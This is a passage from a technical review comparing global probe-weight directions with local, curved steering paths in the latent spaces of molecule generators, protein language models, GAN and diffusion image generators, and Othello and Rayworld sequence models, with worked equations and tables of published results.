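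A linear probe can also have a low R² because the feature is rare. Suppose 2% of molecules contain a spiro atom, and that along some direction they lie on average two standard deviations above the others, with the same normal spread in both groups. A linear probe along this direction would rank a molecule with a spiro atom above one without it 92% of the time, an AUROC of 0.92. Its R² would be only 0.07, because the rare molecules contribute little to the total variance. A nonlinear probe could get a higher R² from the same direction by predicting almost zero up to a threshold and then rising sharply. Steering along a global direction might still work in such a case, but with no visible effect until the representation crosses the threshold. For rare features, it would help to report AUROC and to decode molecules steered along the direction, even when R² is low, before trying a more complicated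 method.

### Local directions

A nonlinear probe has no single weight vector, but it has a gradient at every point, the direction in which its prediction rises fastest. Local steering takes a small step along the gradient, computes the gradient again at the new point and repeats:

z̃ₖ₊₁ = z̃ₖ + η∇f(z̃ₖ) / ‖∇f(z̃ₖ)‖

Here f is the nonlinear probe, η is the step size and z̃ is the latent vector in standardised coordinates. Each molecule follows its own path, which can bend. With a linear probe, the path would be a straight line.

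Elabid and colleagues propose local steering but leave it to future work, and they describe the gradient as a hypothesis to be verified by decoding. As described earlier, they compute the global directions by dividing the standardised weights by each coordinate's standard deviation, whereas the local recipe multiplies by it. A difference in results between the two methods could therefore come from the scaling rather than from curvature.

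Wei and colleagues did decode local paths, in their own generator. Following the gradient of a neural property predictor gave average success rates of 7.6% (strict) and 28.8% (relaxed), compared with 6.2% and 22.8% for the classifier's fixed direction. The strict rate rose from 3.2% to 7.1% for predicted activity at a dopamine receptor, but only from 6.0% to 6.6% for QED, whose relaxed rate fell. Both rates fell slightly for synthetic accessibility. QED is one of the properties for which local steering is recommended on the basis of the probe gap. The QED result gives that recommendation little support, although it comes from a different model.

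Their main proposal, ChemFlow, is more flexible. It trains a neural network whose gradient gives a velocity for every point in latent space and every moment of the traversal. Training pushes these velocities towards the gradient of the property predictor and makes the flow obey an equation from physics, such as the wave equation. Two versions trained with property labels reached strict success rates of only about 2%, well below both the fixed direction and the plain gradient. Some flows were better at finding a few molecules with extreme values, which is a different goal from raising a property smoothly. On long runs, the fixed direction's outputs often converged on a handful of molecules.

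### Newer results from proteins

The same question applies to protein language models, which work with strings of amino acids. As with SELFIES, every string is formally valid, but here researchers can check for damage with a second program that predicts whether the protein would fold. *Steering Protein Language Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that later papers test. The method adds the difference in mean activations between proteins with high and low values of a property while the model masks and rewrites parts of a starting protein. This vector is as global as a probe's weight vector, although it does not come from a probe.

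Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, applied this method to ESM-2, a widely used protein model. As steering strength rose from 0 to 1, the average predicted solubility of poorly soluble proteins rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while the folding program's confidence score fell from 0.66 to 0.32. One strongly steered protein consisted entirely of the amino acid glycine, yet the solubility predictor scored it 0.99. In another set of proteins, the predicted melting temperature rose from 52.1 °C to 56.9 °C at strength 0.4, then dropped to 45.3 °C at strength 1. The solubility predictor classified only 65% of its test proteins correctly, so its scores are much weaker evidence than properties that RDKit computes from a structure.

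When Zhang and colleagues followed the property predictor's local gradient instead of a global direction, folding confidence again fell as the steps grew. In both cases, each coordinate of the activations moved towards its average for natural proteins, until the activations resembled those for random strings of amino acids. A local direction can adapt to curvature in the predictor, but it doesn't keep the activations within the region where the predictor is reliable.

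Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, control for changes in a protein's properties that their procedure causes by itself. The procedure rewrites 10% of the protein in each of 30 rounds. Without steering, hydrophobicity rose by 0.35 in proteins that started low and fell by 0.28 in those that started high. The researchers therefore steered 40 low-scoring proteins up and 40 high-scoring ones down, and compared the two effects. Steering with a plain mean difference reliably separated "up" from "down" only at the two or three strongest of six settings. They also divided electric charge by protein length before computing any direction, so that the charge direction would not largely encode length.

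The separation became much clearer when a second network, trained on natural activations, pulled each steered activation back towards realistic values. At a moderate strength, the difference in hydrophobicity between "up" and "down" was 0.97 with this correction and 0.11 without it. The correction also raised hydrophobicity at zero strength, but comparing "up" with "down" largely cancels this bias. It did not make the finished proteins fold any better. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the loss of structure to the amount of rewriting and find almost no effect of steering strength, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. But Hinjos and Urcelay's 30 rounds had already reduced folding confidence to a low level before any steering, so steering could not reduce it much further.

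## Visual attributes in image generators

Researchers steered image generators with linear classifiers several years before the experiments on molecules and proteins. Side effects are easy to see in images, for instance when a face that should only look older also gains glasses. The best-known method, InterFaceGAN, worked well for moderate changes to faces. Its limits led researchers to try directions that depend on the starting image.

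### From a random vector to an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent vector z, typically 512 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from photographs. Only the generator is needed after training. Small changes to z usually change the image gradually.

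PGGAN, an early generator of high-resolution faces, feeds its input vector z into its first layer only. StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), first uses a small network to convert z into an intermediate vector, then feeds that vector to every layer. The space of input vectors is called Z, and the space of intermediate vectors is called W. The StyleGAN paper notes that images along a straight line between two latent vectors can have features that neither endpoint has, and treats this as a sign that the latent space mixes different attributes.

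### InterFaceGAN

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, assumed that a flat boundary in latent space separates faces with an attribute from faces without it. To find the boundaries, they generated 500,000 faces from random latent vectors and used a separate network to score each face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the latent vectors of 70% of these faces. The SVM's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the direction n perpendicular to the boundary. To edit a face, they replaced its latent vector z with z + αn and ran the generator again.

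*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, also used a face recognition network to measure how much each edit changed the person's identity. The table lists this change, from 0 (same person) to 1, next to the accuracy of the PGGAN boundaries.

| Attribute | Accuracy, clear cases | Accuracy, all faces | Identity change, PGGAN | Identity change, StyleGAN Z | Identity change, StyleGAN W |
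|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

High accuracy on the clear cases is unsurprising because they are the held-out faces with extreme scores. Accuracy on all faces is lower, partly because the scoring network is unreliable for borderline cases such as middle-aged faces. The 80.1% for eyeglasses is weak evidence because few generated faces have glasses, and a classifier that always predicted "no glasses" might do as well. Accuracy also doesn't predict how clean an edit will be. Smile has one of the least accurate boundaries, but editing it changes identity least.

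The edits worked for all five attributes. The pose classifier had learned only to separate left from right, but moving along its normal turned the head gradually, even to profile views that were rare in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 flawed images by hand, trained another classifier on them, and repaired some images by moving along that classifier's normal.

### Why faces were a favourable case

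InterFaceGAN avoids two of the problems that can make probe weights a poor steering direction. The labels describe the generated image, so any part of the latent vector that the generator ignores cannot help predict them. The coordinates of z are also independent and have equal variance, so the activation pattern of any linear probe on z is parallel to its weight vector.

A further result holds for a linear probe fitted by least squares. Let f(z) be the attribute's score in the generated image. When z follows a standard normal distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

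w = E[z f(z)] = E[∇f(z)]

where E denotes the average over random latent vectors. The probe's weight vector is therefore the average of the local directions in which the attribute rises fastest. A support vector machine trained on extreme cases need not match this average exactly, but the formula shows what a global direction can offer. It works well for every image if the local gradients nearly agree. If they vary widely, it may be right on average and poor for many individual images.

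### How far a step can go

The standard normal distribution also lets us calculate how unusual a steered vector is. For any unit vector n, the coordinate n·z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Shen and colleagues point out that fewer than one random vector in a million lies more than 5 units from a boundary through the origin. In their edits, faces moved beyond about 5 units no longer looked like the same person.

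The length of the vector gives little warning of this. In 512 dimensions, the squared length of z averages 512, so its typical length is √512 ≈ 22.6. Suppose a vector starts on the boundary and moves 10 units along n. Its new length is

√(512 + 100) ≈ 24.7

The vector is only 9% longer, but its coordinate along n is now 10 standard deviations from the mean, a value that random sampling would practically never produce. Its length of 24.7 is somewhat unusual, about three standard deviations above the average. After a step of 5, however, the length is about 23.2, well within the normal range. Comparing a step with the spread along the steering direction is therefore a better test of whether it is too large than checking the vector's length.

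PGGAN and StyleGAN also rescale every input vector to a fixed length, which removes even this weak warning. As α grows, the direction of z + αn approaches that of n for any starting vector z. After rescaling, all starting vectors therefore converge on the same point, and every face eventually turns into the same extreme face. Shen and colleagues generated these limiting images by using n itself as the input. Moving far along any fixed direction in such a generator must therefore lose some of the original face's identity.

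### Correcting for correlated attributes

In PGGAN, making a face older also tended to make it more male, and adding glasses changed both age and gender. The generator had learned these associations from its training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often than other people. If scores are linear in z, the correlation between two scores equals the cosine between their normals, and the measured values roughly agree. The cosine was 0.49 and the correlation was 0.42 for age and gender, and they were 0.52 and 0.47 for gender and eyeglasses. Pose and smile were nearly independent of the other attributes.

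A two-dimensional example shows how to correct for this. Let two attributes have unit weight vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 1 along w₁ raises the first score by 1, but it also raises the second by w₂·w₁ = 0.6. Shen and colleagues remove the overlap by subtracting from w₁ its projection onto w₂:

w₁ − (w₁·w₂)w₂ = (1, 0) − 0.6(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

This step leaves the second score unchanged and raises the first by 0.64. Dividing it by 0.64 gives (1, −0.75), which raises the first score by 1. The corrected step has length 1.25, so keeping the second score unchanged requires a 25% longer step.

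For any number of attributes, put the weight vectors in the rows of a matrix M and the desired score changes in a vector c. If the rows are linearly independent, the shortest step that produces these changes is

δ = M⁺c = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹c

where M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M. Setting c = (1, 0) in the example gives (1, −0.75) again. With the PGGAN cosines, a step that adds glasses while holding the age and gender scores fixed is about 19% longer than the uncorrected step. The cost grows quickly as attributes become harder to separate. For two attributes with a cosine of 0.95, the corrected step is 3.2 times as long, and it may leave the range in which the generator works well.

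With Mahalanobis distance in place of Euclidean length, the shortest step also depends on the covariance matrix Σ of the latent vectors:

δ = ΣMᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹c

For a standard normal latent space, Σ is the identity and the two formulas agree.

Both formulas hold only the probes' scores constant, not the attributes in the image, and they cannot protect an attribute that has no probe. Shen and colleagues changed gender while holding the age and glasses scores constant, and the hair in one image blended into the background. They suggest adding a probe for the background as another constraint.

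### StyleGAN's intermediate space

Linear classifiers separated attributes better in StyleGAN's W space than in its Z space, and long-distance edits gave better results in W. In one example, turning a head in Z changed the skin colour, but the same edit in W did not. Edits in W also changed identity less than those in Z for every attribute except pose.

Moving along the age direction in W added glasses to some faces, even though the normals there were almost perpendicular to one another. The projection step could not prevent this because the age and eyeglasses normals barely overlapped, leaving almost nothing to subtract. The eyeglasses probe's score hardly changed when glasses appeared in the image. Shen and colleagues describe this as an age direction that includes glasses. In the later paper, they suggest that the linear boundaries in W may be inaccurate and that a nonlinear classifier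 might help. Perpendicular weight vectors are therefore not enough to establish that two edits are independent, so one has to check the generated outputs, as with molecules.

StyleGAN also allows edits to only some layers, because each layer receives its own copy of the intermediate vector. Editing only the third and fourth of its 18 layers raised the gender score almost as much as editing all of them (0.44 compared with 0.45) and changed identity slightly less (0.37 compared with 0.40). The last ten layers barely affected any of the five attributes, so leaving them unedited can preserve details such as skin colour and background without weakening the edit much.

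### Directions that depend on the starting image

In *StyleFlow*, Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed vector with a learned, reversible transformation of W. They trained it on 10,000 generated faces labelled with attributes such as age, expression, pose and lighting. To edit a face, they run the transformation backwards with the face's current attributes, which gives a code for everything else, then run it forwards with the new attributes. The resulting change follows a curved path that depends on the starting face.

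For the same kind of edit, such as adding a smile, the directions from different starting faces differed by up to 36°. If two faces need directions 36° apart, using one face's direction for the other gives only 81% of the intended movement (cos 36° ≈ 0.81) and adds a sideways movement of 59% of the step's length, which may change other attributes.

Abdal and colleagues tested several methods by changing pose, lighting and expression one after another. A face recognition network matched the final image to the original person in 95% of cases for StyleFlow, 30% for InterFaceGAN and 55% for GANSpace, which uses fixed directions found without labels. StyleFlow's images were also more realistic as measured by Fréchet inception distance (lower is better), scoring 53.2 compared with 67.1 for InterFaceGAN and 64.7 for GANSpace. But when only the expression was changed, GANSpace preserved identity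 slightly better.

StyleFlow differs from InterFaceGAN in more than its curved paths, so these results don't isolate the benefit of curved paths. It learns all attributes together, which caused fewer side effects than learning them one at a time, and it edits only selected layers. Without the layer selection, it still preserved identity in 90% of cases. Replacing its curved path with a straight line to the same endpoint also gave better results than the competing methods, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing a direction for each face. However, StyleFlow needs attribute labels, and it worked best with generators trained on high-quality datasets, mainly of faces.

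Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*, isolated the effect of position-dependent paths more carefully. They trained a small network to give a direction at every point in W, using an objective that rewarded changes to the target attribute and penalised changes to others. They trained a fixed direction with the same objective. Human raters chose which edit better achieved the intended change and which better preserved the original image. The table shows the position-dependent path's margin over the fixed direction, in percentage points.

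| Position-dependent path compared with | Faces, intended change | Faces, preservation | Outdoor scenes, intended change | Outdoor scenes, preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | +34 | +4 | +47 | −20 |
| Fixed direction, same training | +10 | +5 | +48 | +31 |

For faces, the lead of position-dependent paths over fixed directions shrank from 34 points to 10 when both were trained with the same objective, so much of InterFaceGAN's disadvantage came from how it chose its direction. For outdoor scenes, a better objective did not close the gap. Fixed directions for lush vegetation mainly made surfaces greener, while the position-dependent paths added grass and trees. InterFaceGAN scored better on preservation for scenes because it often made no visible change.

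The results also depended on the attribute. InterFaceGAN did about as well as the nonlinear method for smiles and bushy eyebrows, which involve small, local changes. Wavy hair and grey hair were harder for both kinds of fixed direction. Khrulkov and colleagues conclude that fixed directions are inadequate for attributes that require changes across the whole image, though they acknowledge that a different generator design might arrange those attributes more simply.

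### Curved paths without labels

Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021), in *WarpedGANSpace*, looked for curved paths without using attribute labels. They define a smooth function as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps in latent space,

f(z) = Σᵢ aᵢ exp(−γᵢ‖z − sᵢ‖²)

where sᵢ is the centre of a bump, aᵢ its height, and γᵢ controls how narrow it is. Each path follows the gradient of one such function. The bumps come in pairs with opposite heights, and when they are very wide, the gradient points almost the same way everywhere, so the path becomes a straight line. During training, a second network looks at images before and after a step and has to identify which function produced the change. This favours functions with clearly distinguishable effects. Researchers then use existing attribute classifiers to find out what each path does.

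On a face generator, the curved path most closely associated with turning the head covered 43.7°, while paths of the same length along fixed directions covered 18.9° and 17.7°. For nodding, the curved path covered 22.5°, compared with 8.3° and 7.5° for the fixed directions. The improvement was smaller for smiles, and for race the curved path covered a smaller range than either fixed direction. The fixed directions in this comparison also came from methods without labels, so the results don't show how the curved paths would compare with InterFaceGAN.

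*On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019) compared straight and nonlinear paths for transformations such as zooming in BigGAN, which generates many kinds of objects. The straight path fell short of the requested zoom but produced more realistic images than the nonlinear path. With both paths, the generator could change a property more for object classes whose training photographs varied more in that property. Changing the path may therefore not overcome a lack of suitable training examples.

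Updating the direction can help over long distances, even without learned curves. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) compared global directions in StyleGAN2's W space with local directions computed at the starting point. Over a distance of 12, the local directions kept images more stable, even along a straight line. Recomputing the direction along the way gave a curved path on which images rarely broke down. The paper attributes the difference to the shape of W, where the main directions of variation change from place to place.

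### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. It therefore has no single latent vector like a GAN's z, so a researcher has to choose where to add a direction and at which steps.

A common choice is h-space, the activations at the narrowest point of the U-Net, the network that predicts the noise. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes how the Asyrp method uses it. To edit a photograph, Asyrp first converts it into noise by running a deterministic version of the generation process in reverse. It then regenerates the image, adding a shift Δh to the h-space activations during the steps that determine the image's overall content. Each step combines an estimate of the finished image with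 a term for the remaining noise, and Asyrp uses the shifted activations only to compute the estimate.

*Decoding Diffusion* (2024) lists properties that researchers have reported for h-space, including linearity, homogeneity and consistency across denoising steps. These properties would let one fixed shift work on many images, at different strengths and at every step. The paper also notes that semantic directions have been harder to find in diffusion models than in GANs. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that Asyrp's separate treatment of the two terms mainly amplifies an edit. Scaling up the direction instead gave very similar images and avoided running the U-Net twice at each step. The paper also computes local directions for each image by finding which changes in h-space alter the predicted noise most.

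*PolyGandr* (Li, Li et al., 2026) returns to global directions in an interactive editing tool. Users choose two groups of examples, and the tool adds a multiple of their mean difference to any starting image. In StyleGAN2, an age direction worked on both a male and a female face, but the female face began to look male at the far end of the path. Choosing different examples for the young group removed this effect. The path was still straight, which suggests that the original direction contained a confound.

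The tool also works with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL, which Li and colleagues used to design chairs. Averaging the latent representations of several chairs produced blurred images. Averaging reduces variance. For example, vectors drawn from a 512-dimensional standard normal distribution have a typical length of 22.6, but the average of two independent ones has a typical length of only 16.0. Li and colleagues restored detail by adding noise to the average and denoising it again. This helps produce a coherent chair, but the final image then depends on the model's reconstruction as well as the chosen mixture.

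Li and colleagues treat straight-line steering as a fast approximation that may be valid only near the starting point. They warn that a long straight path can leave the data manifold, the region that natural representations occupy, and pass through areas where the model produces poor images. Their evidence is example images, and they do not measure how global and local directions compare. They propose paths that follow the manifold for longer distances, but their tool keeps the fixed vector because it is quick to compute and users can see immediately where it fails.

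## Board positions and simulated worlds in sequence models

An edit's effect can be easier to check in a board game than in an image, because the rules determine exactly which moves are legal after the edit, so researchers can count the model's errors. Steering with probe weights had one of its clearest successes on a model of the game Othello, although the first linear probes on that model did poorly. In a simulated world of moving discs, linear probes decoded the discs' positions well, but steering with them failed.

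### A model trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can affect distant squares.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the moves, not the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this accuracy, because a second model, whose training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

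To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% for linear probes on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. They concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

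They then used the nonlinear probes to edit the model's representation of the board. To change the colour of one disc, they adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new board, and repeated this at each later layer. They took the model's N most probable moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The best edits left an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without an edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model therefore uses this representation to predict moves. At this stage, Othello looked like a case where local directions work but no global direction exists.

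### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but changed the disc labels from black and white to "mine" for the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, above the 98.7% of a nonlinear probe with black and white labels.

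Nanda and colleagues then steered the model with a single vector addition at each layer. To give a disc to the player about to move, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" weights for that square. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. Removing a disc with the "empty" weights left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method and 2.73 without an edit.

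A little algebra shows how the labels can make this difference. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of a disc, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × t

Suppose the activations store m and t along two separate directions. Then m is an affine function of the activation, but c is a product of two coordinates. If all four combinations of m and t are equally common, c is uncorrelated with both m and t, and a linear probe cannot tell black from white. A step along the direction for m makes the disc black on black's turns and white on white's turns. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and its gradient gives the correct direction for changing the disc's colour on each turn. This would explain why the original edits worked.

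The linear black/white probe still reached 75% accuracy because many squares are easy to predict without tracking the game. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe with a "floor", the accuracy that simple inputs allow. Disc placements, ignoring flips, account for the black/white probe's score, but the mine/yours probe scores higher than placements alone allow.

Whether a property is affine can depend on how researchers label it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a model that computes gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. The representation is linear in squared distance but not in distance. Adding 1 to the stored value raises a distance of 1 to 1.41, but a distance of 10 only to 10.05. A global direction still increases every distance, but by uneven amounts. The black/white labels cause a worse problem, because the same step has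 opposite effects on alternate turns. When a linear probe does poorly, other labels are worth trying before local directions.

### How exact the direction must be

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) later confirmed, in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, that adding probe weights works in Othello. They reached almost zero errors even when they changed several squares at once, but they tuned the steering strengths separately for each test position, so their result does not show that one strength works for every position. They also found that the 192 probe directions (three for each of 64 squares) can be built from one set of vectors for squares and another for disc ownership. Probes with this structure were 99% accurate with little more than half as many parameters.

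In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on pairs of games with different rules, including standard Othello paired with a game in which enclosed discs disappear. For this pair, the two games' probe directions had an average cosine of about 0.67, yet the standard Othello probes could edit boards in the other game almost as well as that game's own probes. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the exact direction, since a vector almost 50° away can work nearly as well.

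### Which layers use the board

Li and colleagues edited several layers because later layers can read the old board from parts of the network that the edit did not reach. In one example, the model changed an edited disc back in the next layer, and the edit lasted only after they repeated it. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that later layers undo the edit.

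Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited the model's board representation one layer at a time. Edits in the middle layers changed the predicted moves, but edits in the last two layers had no effect, although linear probes there were 99.5% accurate. The model has apparently used the board to choose its moves by then, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. A linear probe could also decode the board in a one-layer model that played legally about 95% of the time, but editing that representation did not affect the moves.

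### Rayworld

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, compared Othello with Rayworld, a continuous world they designed. In Rayworld, two discs move in straight lines at constant speed across a flat area. An observer sees them through a fan of 128 rays. Each ray returns the brightness of the nearest disc it hits, or zero if it hits nothing, so each frame is a strip of 128 numbers. The observer has to infer depth from how many rays a disc covers and which disc hides the other.

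A transformer the same size as the Othello model was trained to predict the next frame from the previous ones. The state of the simulated world consists of eight numbers, with two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates for each of two discs. An edit moves one disc to a random free position and leaves the velocities unchanged. The simulator can render the frame that should follow, which gives an exact target for the model's prediction.

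Brodjian and colleagues tested four ways of editing the activation:

- The probe edit uses the pseudoinverse of a linear probe's weights to find the smallest change, in standardised coordinates, that makes the probe report the target state. Its directions are the same for every input.
- The average-shift edit moves along the average change in the activation per unit of each state variable, which is the activation pattern from the first section.
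- The gradient edit follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe for 100 steps and repeats this at later layers.
- The inverse map is a small neural network trained in the opposite direction from a probe. It takes a complete simulator state, predicts the matching activation, and replaces the old activation at one layer.

### Two measures of an edit

The Edit Index covers only the part of the output that should change. Let d_new be the root-mean-square distance from the model's prediction to the correct frame after the edit, and d_old the distance to the frame that would have followed without it. Then

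Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

The index is +1 if the prediction matches the new frame and −1 if it matches the old one. A value near 0 means the prediction is equally far from both, for example when a disc fades halfway at its old position and appears at half brightness at the new one.

Edit Fidelity covers the whole output and compares the error after the edit with the error of making no edit:

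Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error with the edit) / (error without the edit)

Both errors are distances from the correct new frame. A fidelity of 1 means a perfect result, and 0 means the edit did no better than leaving the model alone. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if the index is at least 0.4 and the fidelity at least 0.25. In Othello, they apply the same measures to the predicted probabilities of moves.

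### Where linear edits worked

The table gives the Edit Index for each method, with fidelity in brackets. The second column shows the fraction of a trivial guess's error that the linear probe removes, which for positions is its R². "Categories" means that the probe classifies each disc's apparent width and sideways position into bins instead of predicting its coordinates.

| Setting | Linear probe | Probe edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
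|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.98 | +0.82 (0.70) | +0.83 (0.72) | +0.81 (0.62) |
| Othello, simpler placement | 0.95 | +0.35 (0.17) | −0.06 (0.21) | +0.66 (0.49) |
| Othello, simpler placement, no flips | 0.99 | −0.23 (0.19) | −0.96 (−0.01) | −0.03 (0.26) |
| Othello, standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | −0.95 (0.00) | −0.97 (−0.01) | −0.93 (−0.01) |
| Rayworld, 128 rays, positions | 0.87 | −0.10 (0.04) | −0.16 (0.04) | +0.59 (0.66) |
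| Rayworld, 8 rays, positions | 0.89 | +0.21 (0.00) | −0.07 (0.12) | +0.71 (0.73) |
| Rayworld, 8 rays, categories | 0.94 | +0.38 (0.05) | +0.46 (0.46) | +0.87 (0.73) |
| Rayworld, 5 rays, positions | 0.85 | +0.14 (0.15) | −0.10 (0.14) | +0.81 (0.77) |
| Rayworld, 5 rays, categories | 0.93 | +0.51 (0.30) | +0.60 (0.54) | +0.91 (0.75) |

The probe edit succeeded in only two of the 14 settings in the main experiments: standard Othello, and Rayworld with five rays and categories. Each score is the best result over many layers and step sizes, which already favours the editing methods.

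In standard Rayworld, the probe edit raised the index from −0.93 for the unedited prediction to −0.10, but its fidelity was only 0.04, so the frame as a whole barely improved. Neither using average-shift directions nor repeating the probe edit at every later layer solved the problem. The best result from either was an index of −0.02 at a fidelity of 0.02.

The Othello variant with standard placement and no flips has the most accurate probe and some of the worst edits. Every game fills the same checkerboard, so the location of a disc determines its colour. A linear probe is therefore perfectly accurate even on an untrained network, and training doesn't require the model to store colour separately from location. The training games also include no examples of which moves would be legal if a disc had the other colour.

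With simpler placement and no flips, legal moves do depend on colour. An inverse map fitted to all moves failed, but one fitted only to the 20th move reached +0.86 at that move. It also worked at nearby even-numbered moves but failed at odd-numbered ones, when the other player is about to move. Using black and white labels for the all-moves map did not help (+0.06). The encoding seems to depend on whose turn it is in a way that neither set of labels accounts for.

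### How a readable position can resist steering

A small example shows how a linear probe can be perfect while steering along it fails. Suppose a disc lights one of five rays, and the activation z is simply a picture of the rays, with a 1 at the disc's position x and 0 elsewhere. If every position is equally common, the shortest exact probe is

x = w·z + 3, with w = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2)

The probe edit for one unit of x is w/‖w‖² = (−0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2). The average shift of the activation per unit of x is the same vector, so replacing the weights with the activation pattern changes nothing. Moving the disc from position 2 to position 4 gives

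(0, 1, 0, 0, 0) + 2(−0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2) = (−0.4, 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0.4)

The probe's output is now exactly 4, but the picture is still brightest at position 2. If the model outputs this picture, the Edit Index is −0.6 and the fidelity is 0.11. The correct activation is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which an inverse map could produce directly.

In this example, position is an affine function of every natural activation, but those activations do not move along a straight line as the position changes. A nonlinear probe need not help, because this linear probe is already exact and its gradient is the same everywhere. Treating each position as a separate class helps, because the step from class 2 to class 4 is then (0, −1, 0, 1, 0), which moves the disc perfectly.

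Brodjian and colleagues suspect that the Rayworld model works similarly, shifting its recent frames and gradually drawing the next one without ever forming a separate representation of the discs' coordinates. When they passed activations from intermediate layers directly to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame appeared after the third of eight blocks and most of it after the fifth. The inverse map's index first exceeded 0.4 after the third block and levelled off around the fifth.

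### Which explanations the experiments separate

Untouched copies of the state at other layers or earlier sequence positions do not explain why linear edits fail in Rayworld. The inverse map writes at only one layer and only at the latest position, yet it succeeds in changing the next frame. Linear copies within the same activation are also an unlikely explanation, because the average-shift edit would move all of them together.

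Copies at earlier positions do matter over longer periods. In 32 test cases, the inverse map's index was +0.61 for the edited frame and −0.63 one frame later, because the model read the original frames again. Brodjian and colleagues made the edit last by also rewriting the history to match. In Othello with simpler placement and no flips, they applied the inverse map at both the current move and the move that placed the disc. This raised the index from −0.03 to +0.40, so an older copy may explain part of the failure there.

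Poor visibility is not the main problem either. In one version of Rayworld, each disc's brightness fades smoothly towards its edge, so even a tiny movement changes the frame. The linear probe's R² rose to 0.96, but the probe edit still scored −0.09 at a fidelity of 0.02. A version with five observers around the discs gave a similar result.

It is harder to tell whether steering fails because the encoding is curved or because the probes detect position in a part of the activation that later layers ignore. A curved encoding would explain why categories help and why both probe weights and average shifts fail. But a probe on the untrained network already reached an R² of 0.74, so much of the decodable information comes from the input rather than from anything the model learned. One could test for curvature by computing average shifts only from examples near the starting position and trying short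 moves. If these local shifts worked where the global ones failed, curvature would be the better explanation.

The inverse map's success is also less informative than it seems, because the map may supply much of the drawing itself. A separate network trained to draw the next frame directly from the simulator state, without the transformer, scored +0.61 at a fidelity of 0.66, almost the same as the inverse map. The map also needs a complete description of the world, because it replaces the whole activation. Eight numbers are enough for Rayworld, but nobody has such a description for an ordinary text. A user who wants to change only a text's tone needs a method that preserves everything else.

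### Changing what the model has to store

Brodjian and colleagues argue that a model needs to store only what helps it predict, and that it can predict Rayworld's frames without storing the discs' coordinates. To test this, they trained a model to draw each frame from a new viewpoint, which they gave it only after it had processed the previous frame. In one version, the model had to draw the next frame from an activation it had computed before receiving the viewpoint, so that activation had to contain enough information for every possible viewpoint.

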